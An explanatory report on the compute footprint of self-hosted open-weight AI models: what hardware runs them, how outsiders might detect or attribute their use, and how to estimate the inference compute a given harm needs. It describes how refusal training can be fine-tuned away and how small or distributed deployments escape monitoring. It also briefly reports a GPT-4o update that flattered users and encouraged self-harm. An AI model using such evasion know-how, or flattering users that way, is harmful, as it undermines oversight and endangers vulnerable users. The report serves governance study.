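# Which harms from self-hosted AI models need enough computing power to be detected

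## Running an AI model on your own hardware

Self-hosting an AI model means running it on hardware the user controls, instead of sending questions to a company that runs it. People can do this because developers including Mistral in France, Moonshot AI in China, and OpenAI and Google in the United States publish some of their models as files. Anyone can download one of these open-weight models, run it, change it and pass it on. Many organisations have ordinary reasons to self-host, such as keeping confidential data in-house, and Mistral uses self-hosting as a selling point for its newest large model.

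The same privacy covers someone who wants a model's help with a crime. A company that runs a model for its customers can read what they type and close the accounts of those who misuse it. Nobody can do this when people run a copy on their own machines. Outsiders may still notice the machine, its purchase or rental, or the electricity it uses, but the amount of computing needed ranges from a little to a lot, depending on the kind of misuse.

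The user downloads the model's weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that the developer set during training, along with instructions for combining them. Running the model to produce output is called inference. The model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and generates them one at a time, with a new round of arithmetic for each. An ordinary processor does this slowly, so most people use an accelerator, a chip that performs many multiplications at once. The accelerator is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), either the kind sold to gamers or a much larger version built for data centres.

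Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Mistral trained its Large 4 model for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia GPUs (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*), but a user can run it on one server with eight GPUs (Digital Matters, 2026, *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4*). Someone who downloads the weights gets the trained model without paying for the training or leaving the traces that a training run of that size leaves.

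### What the developer loses at release

A closed model runs on the developer's computers, so every prompt and answer passes through them. This lets the developer check who its customers are, watch for misuse, enforce its rules, and filter prompts and answers (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). These controls don't apply to a downloaded model, because it can run without any connection to the developer, who then receives no prompts. The developer can ship a filter with the weights, but the user can choose not to run it.

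Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and that training is retained when the weights are copied. A determined owner can remove it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on a small set of chosen examples. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a post from 2025, says that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes were enough to undo the tamper-resistant methods of the time. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of text models whose owners have fine-tuned the safeguards away are already in circulation. So when Mistral reports that Large 4 refused 96.6 per cent of malicious requests in its cybersecurity tests, the figure describes the model as shipped and is a poor guide to how a copy will behave after a hostile user has fine-tuned it.

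A developer also cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the old version after learning from outside testers that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same for downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A hosting site can slow the spread of a model by removing the file, but existing copies keep working.

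A developer therefore loses control of an open model on release day, so it has to take any useful precautions beforehand. Mistral planned about three weeks of testing with developers, security specialists and government authorities before it published Large 4. Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Some evidence suggests that removing data works better than training a model to refuse. In research by the UK AI Security Institute with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, models trained on data filtered for harmful material resisted hostile fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models with defences added after training. It is less clear whether this extends to hacking, which Casper and colleagues give as an example of a skill that attackers and defenders share.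 They leave open how far filtering can limit such skills.

### Home computer, owned server, rented machine

"Hardware the user controls" covers three different situations. The most private is a home computer, typically a desktop with a gaming graphics card. Its owner bought it in a shop, perhaps for games, and runs it on household electricity.

A company, a university or a well-funded criminal group might instead own a server with several data-centre accelerators, which someone has to order from a supplier, house, power and cool. Nobody outside the organisation reads the prompts here either, but more people know that the machine exists.

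The third option is to rent such a server by the hour from a cloud company. The renter loads the downloaded weights and runs them with their own software, so the company can see the account, the payment and how many accelerators are in use, but normally not the prompts. Renting avoids the upfront expense of buying hardware, which matters a good deal for the largest models. The cloud company Hyperstack has published instructions for running Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 32 of its rented GPUs for $64 an hour in total, or a little over $1,500 a day.

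A fourth arrangement, using an open-weight model through a hosted service, resembles self-hosting but is different. Moonshot, Mistral and various independent companies offer such services and charge by the token. Customers' prompts pass through the provider's computers, so the provider can monitor them much as the developer of a closed model would. Everything below concerns people who run the weights themselves.

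### What runs on what at the end of 2026

Memory decides which machine can run which model. The weights have to sit in the accelerator's own fast memory while it works, or the work slows down badly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI, estimates the requirement with a simple sum:

memory needed = weights + working memory for the conversation + overhead

The first term depends on how precisely the machine stores each parameter. Developers commonly train with 16 bits per parameter, but users can round the numbers to 8 or 4 bits, which is called quantization, with a modest loss of quality. At 4 bits, Epoch AI allows 0.54 bytes per parameter, including some bookkeeping data. It adds about 6.6 gibibytes for a conversation of 8,000 tokens and 2 gibibytes for overhead. On these figures, a 24-gigabyte RTX 4090, Nvidia's previous top gaming card, has room for about 27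 billion parameters. The 32-gigabyte RTX 5090, which sold for under $2,500 when Epoch AI made the estimate, has room for about 40 billion.

That limit falls as the conversation gets longer. Models that reason at length before answering can average 20,000 tokens of output, and at that length the working memory grows to about 15 gibibytes. By the same calculation, the RTX 5090 then has room for only about 25 billion parameters. Developers keep releasing models near this size. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, came out in April 2026 and fits on the card at 4 bits per parameter if the conversation stays short.

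Larger models complicate the calculation because most of them are now mixtures of experts. Such a model consists of many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. According to NVIDIA (2026), Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for any one token, which makes it much faster than its size suggests. The user still needs enough memory for all the parameters because, as Thunder Compute explains, the router can only select experts that the machine has loaded.

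Models like Mistral Small 4, with 119 billion parameters, are a step up from what a gaming card can run. vLLM is a popular program for running models, and its setup guide *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603* calls for two data-centre accelerators, or one Nvidia B200 if the user accepts shorter conversations. Models of about a trillion parameters need a full server. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* guide calls for eight H200s to run an earlier Moonshot model of that size at 4 bits, and Mistral Large 4, also at a trillion parameters, needs eight GPUs with more than a terabyte of memory in total.

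Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is larger still. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were available to download. Kimi, Moonshot's product site, describes the model as Kimi K3 with further training, so it should need the same hardware as K3. The K3 files take up 1.56 terabytes, even though Moonshot already stores most of the weights at 4 bits. vLLM's *Kimi K3* lists a minimum of eight Nvidia GB300 accelerators, or eight comparable ones from AMD, and several such machines for heavy traffic. The cloud company Runpod has a working setup on one rented machine with eight B300s. Hyperstack's 32 GPUs are H100s, an older type that the official guide doesn't list, which suggests that published requirements are slightly less strict than they appear.

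The hardware requirements are even less strict for someone willing to accept lower quality. Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4* lists that model's memory requirement as 1.2 terabytes at 8 bits and 630 gigabytes at 4 bits, but also offers a version cut down to roughly 1 bit per parameter. This version needs 256 to 270 gigabytes and fits on a Mac Studio, a desktop computer that anyone can buy from Apple. Unsloth measured its "top-1 accuracy" at 91 per cent of the original's over coding, agentic tasks, mathematics and other areas. The loss of quality probably matters more on long tasks, where errors accumulate, than on single questions, and a desktop will be slower than a server. Even so, a trillion-parameter model can run on a home computer, so the hardware floor, the least hardware on which a given model runs at all, is lower than the official guides imply.

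### How far behind the best models

None of this would matter much if open models were years behind the closed ones. Epoch AI has measured the delay in two ways.

The first estimate, from 2025, is of how long it takes before a model running on a single gaming card can match the best model in existence. Epoch AI fitted one trend line to the best scores among models small enough for the top Nvidia gaming card of their day, fitted another to the best scores of any model, and averaged the delay between the two. It did this for four measures, with data running to August 2025. The delay was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond and 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, which test knowledge and reasoning. It was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite score, and 12.4 on LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Epoch AI summarizes the delay as 6 to 12 months.

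It also warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, in which case the real delay is somewhat longer. The four delays fit that concern, since the long one comes from the only measure that relies on human judgement of open-ended answers. The three short ones are not independent evidence, because the composite index includes the other two tests. A year therefore looks like a safer single estimate than six months for the delay a person at home would experience. However, small models' LM Arena scores were rising by 125 points a year, against 80 for frontier models, so the gap was closing at that time.

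The second estimate measures how far the best open-weight model of any size lags behind the best closed one, regardless of the hardware needed to run it. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the average lag was four months. Epoch AI based this on its own Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day in the period, it took the best open model then available and found the latest date at which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is lenient because the open model can score lower and still count as a match, as long as the difference is not statistically significant. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher, the lag rose to six months. An earlier version of the estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

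Epoch AI gives two reasons why the gap may be longer than four months. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions their developers could not prepare for, and the leading closed laboratories don't always release their strongest models, so the true frontier is further ahead than the public one. More recent evidence points the other way. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that on 23 October 2026 the Artificial Analysis index had that model at 55, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. One score on one index is weak evidence, and the gap changes with each release, but it would be hard to argue from this score that open models were falling further behind.

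Epoch AI used different measures and periods for the two delays, so one can't be subtracted from the other. As a rough estimate, anyone who can rent a large server gets access to a new ability of the best closed models within about half a year, and anyone with a good gaming card gets it within about a year, if the 2025 figure still holds. Someone who doesn't want to be noticed could therefore wait a few months and use a gaming card instead of renting a server.

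An outsider cannot read the prompts sent to a self-hosted model, so they have to rely on the compute footprint, meaning the accelerators, electricity, purchases and rentals that others can observe when someone uses a model. One person asking a model a few dozen questions at home leaves almost no footprint, while someone running a hundred thousand copies around the clock would need a building to house the hardware. Once a model's weights are public, is the amount of computing the only thing left to observe, and which harms need a lot of it?

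## What makes a use of computing power visible

A use of computing power is visible when at least one outsider has a record of it that stands out from the records of ordinary customers. The outsiders who might notice it are the company that sells the chips, the authority that licenses their export, the cloud company that rents them out, the electricity utility, and an analyst with satellite pictures of the building.

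The visibility of a use of computing power depends mostly on its size, which researchers usually measure in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre accelerator that cost about $30,000 in 2025 and draws roughly one kilowatt, including its share of the server's power. A cloud company can see a single accelerator that it rents out, but an analyst using satellite pictures can see a deployment only if it has thousands of accelerators in one place.

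### Satellites and electricity meters

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, worked out how small a data centre must be for outsiders to be unable to identify it. From above, a larger site can be recognised by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so an array of towers beside a small building stands out. As a site gets smaller, its cooling and electricity use look more like those of an ordinary business.

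| Size in H100s | Steady power draw | Cooling | Ordinary sites with a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as on many hospitals and hotels | Large hospitals, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Common air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | Millions of mid-size commercial premises |

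The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes from one image classifier, built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better than open research. They also think that someone who tried to hide a site of 10,000 H100s, or even 100,000, might succeed.

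Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give similar sizes in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. They judge that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 are probably fairly easy to find. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect that sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

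A utility can also look for steady demand, because accelerators that work around the clock draw almost the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But many other customers have steady demand too, including cryptocurrency mines. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of these in the country, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. A utility would notice a new 10-megawatt customer but could not tell from the meter whether it was running AI. A site that generates its own power may not appear in the utility's records at all.

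None of the machines described so far comes near these sizes. Hyperstack's 32 rented H100s, enough to run Kimi K3, would draw about 32 kilowatts, a third as much as the smallest site in the table. A server with eight H100s would draw about 8 kilowatts, similar to a home charger for an electric car, but it might run all day rather than for a few hours. Such a load would be unusual in a house but not in a workshop. Nvidia rates the RTX 5090 gaming card at 575 watts, while a portable electric heater typically uses 1,500. Running the card at full power for 24 hours therefore takes about as much electricity as running the heater for nine, which a utility could hardly distinguish from extra heating in a cold week. Computing is also harder to detect when it is spread across many small sites than when the same amount is in one place.

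### Chip sellers and export authorities

A chip seller has a record of every order, even for one card, but the record for a gaming card may be only a shop receipt. Data-centre accelerators are easier to follow because few companies make them and most buyers are large. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work would leave on the order of a million without a known owner. Even when the owner is known, the location may not be. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which concentrates on the largest sites, covers only 15 per cent of the chips.

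Governments know less than sellers do, because they learn only what the law makes sellers report. The newest American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to certain foreign companies. These companies, or their parent companies, have their headquarters in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau.

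The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 990 × 16 = 15,840, and the limit is about 760 H100s. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's text of the rule, also requires exporters and data centres to investigate who their customers are and who owns them.

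This would reveal little self-hosting. The limit is nearly a hundred times the eight accelerators that can run a trillion-parameter model, and it depends on where the customer's company has its headquarters. A fraud gang in most other countries could rent more than 760 H100s without triggering this part of the rule. A broader draft rule discussed earlier in the year would have required US approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world, but the Commerce Department withdrew it in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

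### What a cloud company can tell without reading prompts

Cloud companies can see more of a customer's computing use than any other outsider. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what they already record. For billing, a cloud company keeps the customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses, along with the type of hardware and the hours of use. To keep its machines running properly, it measures their power draw and the traffic between them. Some companies also log how heavily each accelerator and its memory are used. A customer can give a false name but can hardly falsify the number of accelerators or the hours, because the company measures those itself.

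These measurements can help show what kind of work the computers are doing, which Heim and colleagues call workload classification. When they wrote, training a leading model kept tens of thousands of accelerators running at a fairly constant rate. The machines exchanged data in regular patterns and communicated little with the outside world. A model that serves the public should look different, because it keeps receiving prompts and sending answers, and its load varies with demand. Heim and colleagues think cloud companies could probably recognise both training and inference at large scale.

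The experiments behind this are encouraging but limited. In one, software used technical measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on an MIT computing cluster to identify which of ten model designs each job was using, with 95 per cent accuracy. Other researchers classified jobs from power draw alone. But the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, and real customers would be more varied. Customers could also disguise their work, though this would probably slow it down. Heim and colleagues add that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

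Estimating the amount of computing is simpler. A cloud company can calculate it from the bill:

computing used = number of accelerators × peak speed × time × share of peak speed achieved

At full speed, 32 H100s perform about 3.2 × 10^16 operations per second (32 × 990 trillion), or 2.7 × 10^21 in a day. The real figure will be lower, since no job keeps every chip fully busy. For a closer estimate, the company can use the chips' built-in counters or measure the data moving through their memory. If a customer is running a model, the total gives a rough idea of how many copies are running and how fast they are producing text.

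A customer's computing use does not show what the model's text is about. Checking which model a customer is running, or whether its safeguards have been removed, would mean looking at code or data, which cloud companies promise not to do unless they need to fix a fault or the law compels them. "Confidential computing" might avoid this problem by using protected areas of a chip to let a customer prove one fact about a job without revealing anything else. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully tested it for this purpose in commercial use. A regulator would also have to make the proof compulsory, because a customer with something to hide would have little reason to volunteer it.

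### Checking who the customer is

Know-your-customer rules require banks to verify who their customers are and report suspicious ones. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed the same for companies that rent out computing power. The government would set a threshold for a customer's total operations, which a cloud company can work out from the chip-hours it bills. Above that threshold, the company would have to verify the customer, look for signs of fraud, keep records, and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile supplied by the government.

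Egan and Heim were partly trying to close a gap in export controls. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could still rent one abroad, and American cloud companies had no duty to find out who was renting. Egan and Heim preferred supervised renting to a ban because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while an exporter cannot take back a chip. Their proposal concerned the development of leading models, and they said in a footnote that policy might cover inference later.

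The US government took up part of the idea in the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (29 January 2024), which would have made American cloud companies identify every foreign customer before opening an account. The companies would have had to collect the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or fell out of use. A separate part covered reports on training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

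The proposed identity checks would have applied to rentals of any size, even free trials, so the provider would have had a verified name for a foreigner who rented one accelerator for an evening. American customers were exempt. The proposal would have done more to expose small-scale misuse than any rule based on the amount of computing, at least when the user rented from an American company. But in March 2025 AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, still listed it as not enacted, and President Trump had by then revoked one of the two executive orders it was meant to implement. The customer checks in the November 2026 rule have the narrower purpose of stopping particular foreign companies from getting around the chip controls.

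### Thresholds for training

When laws refer to an amount of computing, it is almost always the amount used in training. Ansari (2026) compared three sets of rules in *Beyond Training* and found that none places any obligation on inference. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The revoked US Executive Order 14110 required reports on training that used more than 10^26 operations. The United Kingdom's emerging code of practice is voluntary and uses comparable benchmarks.

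For a self-hosted model, the threshold therefore applies to the developer, not the user. Someone running Hyperstack's 32 H100s at full speed would need a hundred years to perform 10^26 operations, and none of those operations would count towards the threshold, because they would all be inference.

The November 2026 rule, which came out after Ansari's survey, is instead based on the computing capacity that a data centre supplies, so it applies to a covered customer even if that customer only runs finished models. The only exception is for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops. The Bureau of Industry and Security nevertheless says the rule is meant to make it harder for companies in countries of concern to train advanced models.

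### Registering clusters by size

Another approach is to register large groups of chips wherever they are and whatever they are used for. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI, and three of them set a size above which a cluster would need a licence or monitoring. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, sets this threshold at 10^17 operations per second, or about 100 H100s. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets it ten times higher. The MIRI draft is by far the strictest, at 16 H100-equivalents, so three ordinary servers with eight H100s each would exceed the limit if they were in the same building. Under that draft, each country would have to move such clusters into declared sites within 120 days and update its register at least every 90 days.

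Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100 chips partly because few individuals own that many, since 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025, and partly because of how long training on them would take. They assume that the chips, doing 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second in total. At that rate, a training run of 10^22 operations, the level at which the draft begins to require monitoring, would take a week, and one of 10^24, which the draft prohibits, would take two years. They acknowledge that clusters of 16 would be hard to find, and suggest that governments rely on compulsory reporting, sales records and interviews with the technicians who build data centres.

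In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added a second limit to close a loophole. A cluster would also have to register if its accelerators had more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, as much as 16 H100s. MIRI made the change because of training, but it would also affect people who only run models. Kimi K3's files are larger than 1,280 gigabytes, so any cluster that held them entirely in accelerator memory would exceed the limit. Users of Mistral Large 4 could stay under it, and a gaming card has far less memory than the limit.

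So even the strictest of these proposals would cover the largest open-weight model but miss most of the others. Registration also would not stop anyone from using Kimi K3. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot feasibly prevent people from using weights that are already public, and say that controlling inference would take more invasive measures. Their inspectors would check that a registered cluster was not training a new model. The draft is a long way from becoming law, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist yet.

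### From detection to attribution

The records that help detect a large computation are much less useful for attribution, which means establishing that the computation serves a harmful purpose. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that satellite pictures can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and think that analysts may sometimes confuse them with other industrial buildings. A cloud company can tell that a customer is running a model on 32 accelerators, but a bank summarising its own documents would be doing the same.

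Suppose that someone nevertheless invented a test for misuse. All the numbers here are made up. There are 100,000 clusters, and one of them is being misused. The test flags a misused cluster 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flags an innocent one 1 per cent of the time. On average it will produce 0.9 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 1,100 is real. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

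| Clusters misused | Misuse the test flags | Innocent clusters it flags | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 1% | about 1 in 1,100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 1% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 0.01% | about 1 in 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1% | about 1 in 12 |

Catching every case of misuse would barely increase the share of alarms that are real, because nearly all alarms come from innocent customers. Cutting false alarms a hundredfold would increase it greatly, but that would require a far better test than the classifiers Heim and colleagues describe, which were only meant to identify the type of job. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, about 1 alarm in 5,600 would be real.

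The last row shows why size matters for attribution as well as detection. If a harm needs a very large cluster, investigators can ignore the small ones, and the same mediocre test becomes usable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. An inspectorate could conceivably visit every site in the first group. In practice the gain would be smaller than the table implies, because one large data centre may serve thousands of customers, and inspectors would still have to work out which of them to investigate.

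Even 90 per cent is generous for a test that cannot read prompts, since harmful work often produces the same measurements as ordinary work, and when the computing is stolen, the account belongs to the victim. Computing records are probably more useful once the police have a suspect from some other source, such as a complaint or a payment. They can then ask a cloud company what that person rented and when, instead of searching through 100,000 innocent customers. Heim and colleagues count investigation after the event among the main benefits of keeping records. It works only if the suspect rented the machine, because someone using their own gaming card has no cloud account to look up.

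## How to estimate the computing a harm needs

Whether a misuse leaves records that stand out depends mostly on how much text the model has to read and write, and how soon the user needs it done. Three formulas convert these into the number of accelerators and the amount of electricity needed. The estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of five, but they can still distinguish a misuse that needs a home computer with one accelerator from one that needs a data centre with 10,000.

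### Operations, accelerators and watts

The total arithmetic is:

operations = 2 × active parameters × tokens

The token count includes every token the model reads or writes. The formula multiplies by 2 because the model uses each active parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains. In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter is active. Kimi K2.6, a mixture of experts, has a trillion parameters but only 32 billion active, so it performs 64 billion operations per token, the same as a dense model with 32 billion parameters. The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention adds little computing for short texts but a great deal for very long ones.

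Dividing the operations by a chip's advertised speed gives too few chips, because a chip running a language model spends much of its time waiting for data from its memory. Measured throughput is a better guide:

accelerators = output tokens ÷ (throughput × seconds available)

Throughput here means the output tokens that one accelerator writes per second. The electricity follows from the number of accelerators:

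power = accelerators × watts per accelerator

For a gaming card, the RTX 5090's rating of 575 watts is accurate enough. The figure for a server accelerator depends on which equipment is included. In the tests for Signal65's *AI On-Premises* (2025), a busy H200, the successor to the H100, drew 680 watts by itself. The one kilowatt per H100 used earlier includes a share of the server's power. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, publishes output per chip and output per megawatt. Dividing the first by the second gives about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, presumably because it includes cooling and other equipment too. The estimates below use one kilowatt, which is a little low for a whole site.

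### Why reading costs less than writing

A model processes a prompt all at once (prefill) but generates its answer one token at a time (decode). During prefill, the chip can fetch the weights from memory once and apply them to thousands of tokens. During decode, it has to fetch the active weights again for each token, along with the stored record of the conversation so far.

A gaming card reads tokens much faster than it writes them. Hardware Corner, a website that tests hardware for running models at home, ran a dense 32-billion-parameter model on an RTX 4090, using 4-bit weights and 16,000 tokens of text. The card read 1,685 tokens per second and wrote 37.7. An RTX 5090 read 2,077 and wrote 50.9. Reading a token therefore took about a fortieth as long as writing one, so an estimate for someone asking short questions at home can ignore the prompt.

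The prompt matters much more on a busy server. Each fetch of the model's weights serves many users, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one. Epoch AI modelled a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, with 8,000 tokens read and 1,000 written per request. When the rack was fully busy, reading took about two-thirds of the computing time. Lengthening the prompts to 128,000 tokens cut the rack's output about 40-fold. An estimate based on output alone would be far too low for a task that is mostly reading, such as searching an archive.

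### Batching

A server gets much more text out of a chip than a single user does because it batches requests, which means processing many of them together. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a dense model on one chip with short texts. The time to write one token for every request in the batch is the larger of two times:

fetching time = bytes per parameter × parameters ÷ memory speed

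arithmetic time = 2 × parameters × requests in the batch ÷ arithmetic speed

Memory speed is measured in bytes per second and arithmetic speed in operations per second. The chip can fetch and calculate simultaneously, so the slower process determines the total time. Fetching takes as long for one request as for a hundred, because all of them use the same weights. As long as fetching is slower, the chip can serve another request in almost no extra time.

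The gain stops when the two times are equal, which happens at this batch size:

requests = bytes per parameter × arithmetic speed ÷ (2 × memory speed)

An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second. If each parameter takes up 2 bytes and needs 2 operations per token, the chip's total output stops rising at 2 × 990 ÷ (2 × 3.35), or about 296 simultaneous requests. Beyond that, each user waits longer.

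Real chips gain less than this, partly because they also have to fetch each user's separate conversation record. Signal65 measured one H200 running gpt-oss-120b, with prompts of 2,048 tokens and answers of 128:

| Requests at once | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 190 |
| 8 | 95 | 760 |
| 64 | 35 | 2,240 |
| 128 | 21 | 2,668 |

With 128 requests, the chip generated 14 times as many tokens per second as with one, but doubling from 64 to 128 added only 19 per cent. These speeds seem to leave out the time spent reading prompts. Signal65's separate count of all tokens, both read and generated, implies about 1,240 output tokens per second with 128 requests.

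Conversely, serving each user faster reduces a chip's total throughput. In one test in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed for each user from 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the chip's total from about 5,900 to 200.

Batching also works on a gaming card. Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, got 4,678 tokens per second from an RTX 5090 by sending 64 requests at once to a small 8-billion-parameter model. Hardware Corner got 145 tokens per second from the same card with a single request to a model of that size. A home user with thousands of short, similar jobs can therefore produce perhaps 30 times as much text as one chatting with the model.

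### Two reference speeds

A reasonable reference speed for one person using a gaming card is 40 output tokens per second. This lies between Hardware Corner's results for the RTX 4090 and 5090, and the model in those tests was about as large as such cards can hold. Many users will get faster output. In April 2026 The AI Bench, a small benchmarking site, measured 194 tokens per second on an RTX 5090 with a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active.

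Server speeds vary more, as SemiAnalysis found in 2026 with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000:

| Model | Total parameters | Accelerator | Speed for each user | Output tokens per second per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | H100 | 50 | about 1,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | B200 | 50 | about 4,900 |
| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | B200 | 75 | 1,244 |
| MiniMax M3 | 428 billion | B200 | 75 | 956 |
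| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | B200 | 50 | about 380 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | B200 | 75 | 255 |

The rounded figures are converted from speeds that count tokens read as well as written. SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100* gives 8,973 tokens per second, but only one token in nine is output, so the chip writes about 1,000 per second and reads about 8,000. Dividing by nine also converts the 44,489 in SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b* and the 3,449 in SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B200*. The other three figures come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview*, which reports output directly. Those three are also raised by speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together.

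A reference rate of 2,000 output tokens per second per chip falls between the speeds of an H100 and a B200 running gpt-oss-120b, a model many people could run. It is about five times the speed of a B200 running Kimi K2.6 in these tests. A skilled operator with better equipment might still exceed it. Epoch AI's model of the 72-chip rack estimates about 5,600 tokens per second per chip for Kimi K2.6, roughly ten times what SemiAnalysis measured on B200s at a similar speed for each user. Epoch AI fitted its model to real tests, but most of them used far fewer chips than a full rack.

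The reference speed of 40 tokens per second usually underestimates how fast a model can run at home, so a harm that takes only a few hours at that speed really is small. The figure of 2,000 overestimates the speed of a large operation that uses H100s or a very large model, so one that needs thousands of accelerators even at that speed is probably large. Both figures will become outdated, since the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

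### What "a lot of compute" can mean

Suppose a library wants a model to write a 500-token description, or about 375 words, for each of 200,000 books. The model works from short catalogue entries, so reading them adds negligible computing. To write the 100 million tokens of output, a dense model with 32 billion parameters would perform 2 × 32 billion × 100 million operations, or 6.4 × 10^18. That is less than a millionth of the European Union's threshold for training.

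At 40 tokens per second, one gaming card would take 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, and use about 400 kilowatt-hours of electricity. A server accelerator at 2,000 tokens per second would take 14 hours and use about 14 kilowatt-hours. If the library is in a hurry, it needs more chips:

| Deadline | Gaming cards, one request each | Batched server accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 (0.6 kilowatts) | 1 (1 kilowatt) |
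| 1 day | 29 (17 kilowatts) | 1 (1 kilowatt) |
| 1 hour | 695 (400 kilowatts) | 14 (14 kilowatts) |
| 1 minute | 41,667 (24 megawatts) | 834 (834 kilowatts) |

The gaming-card column shows the slowest case, because a sensible librarian would batch this job. With batching, one card running the small model that Knoop and Holtmann tested could finish it in about six hours.

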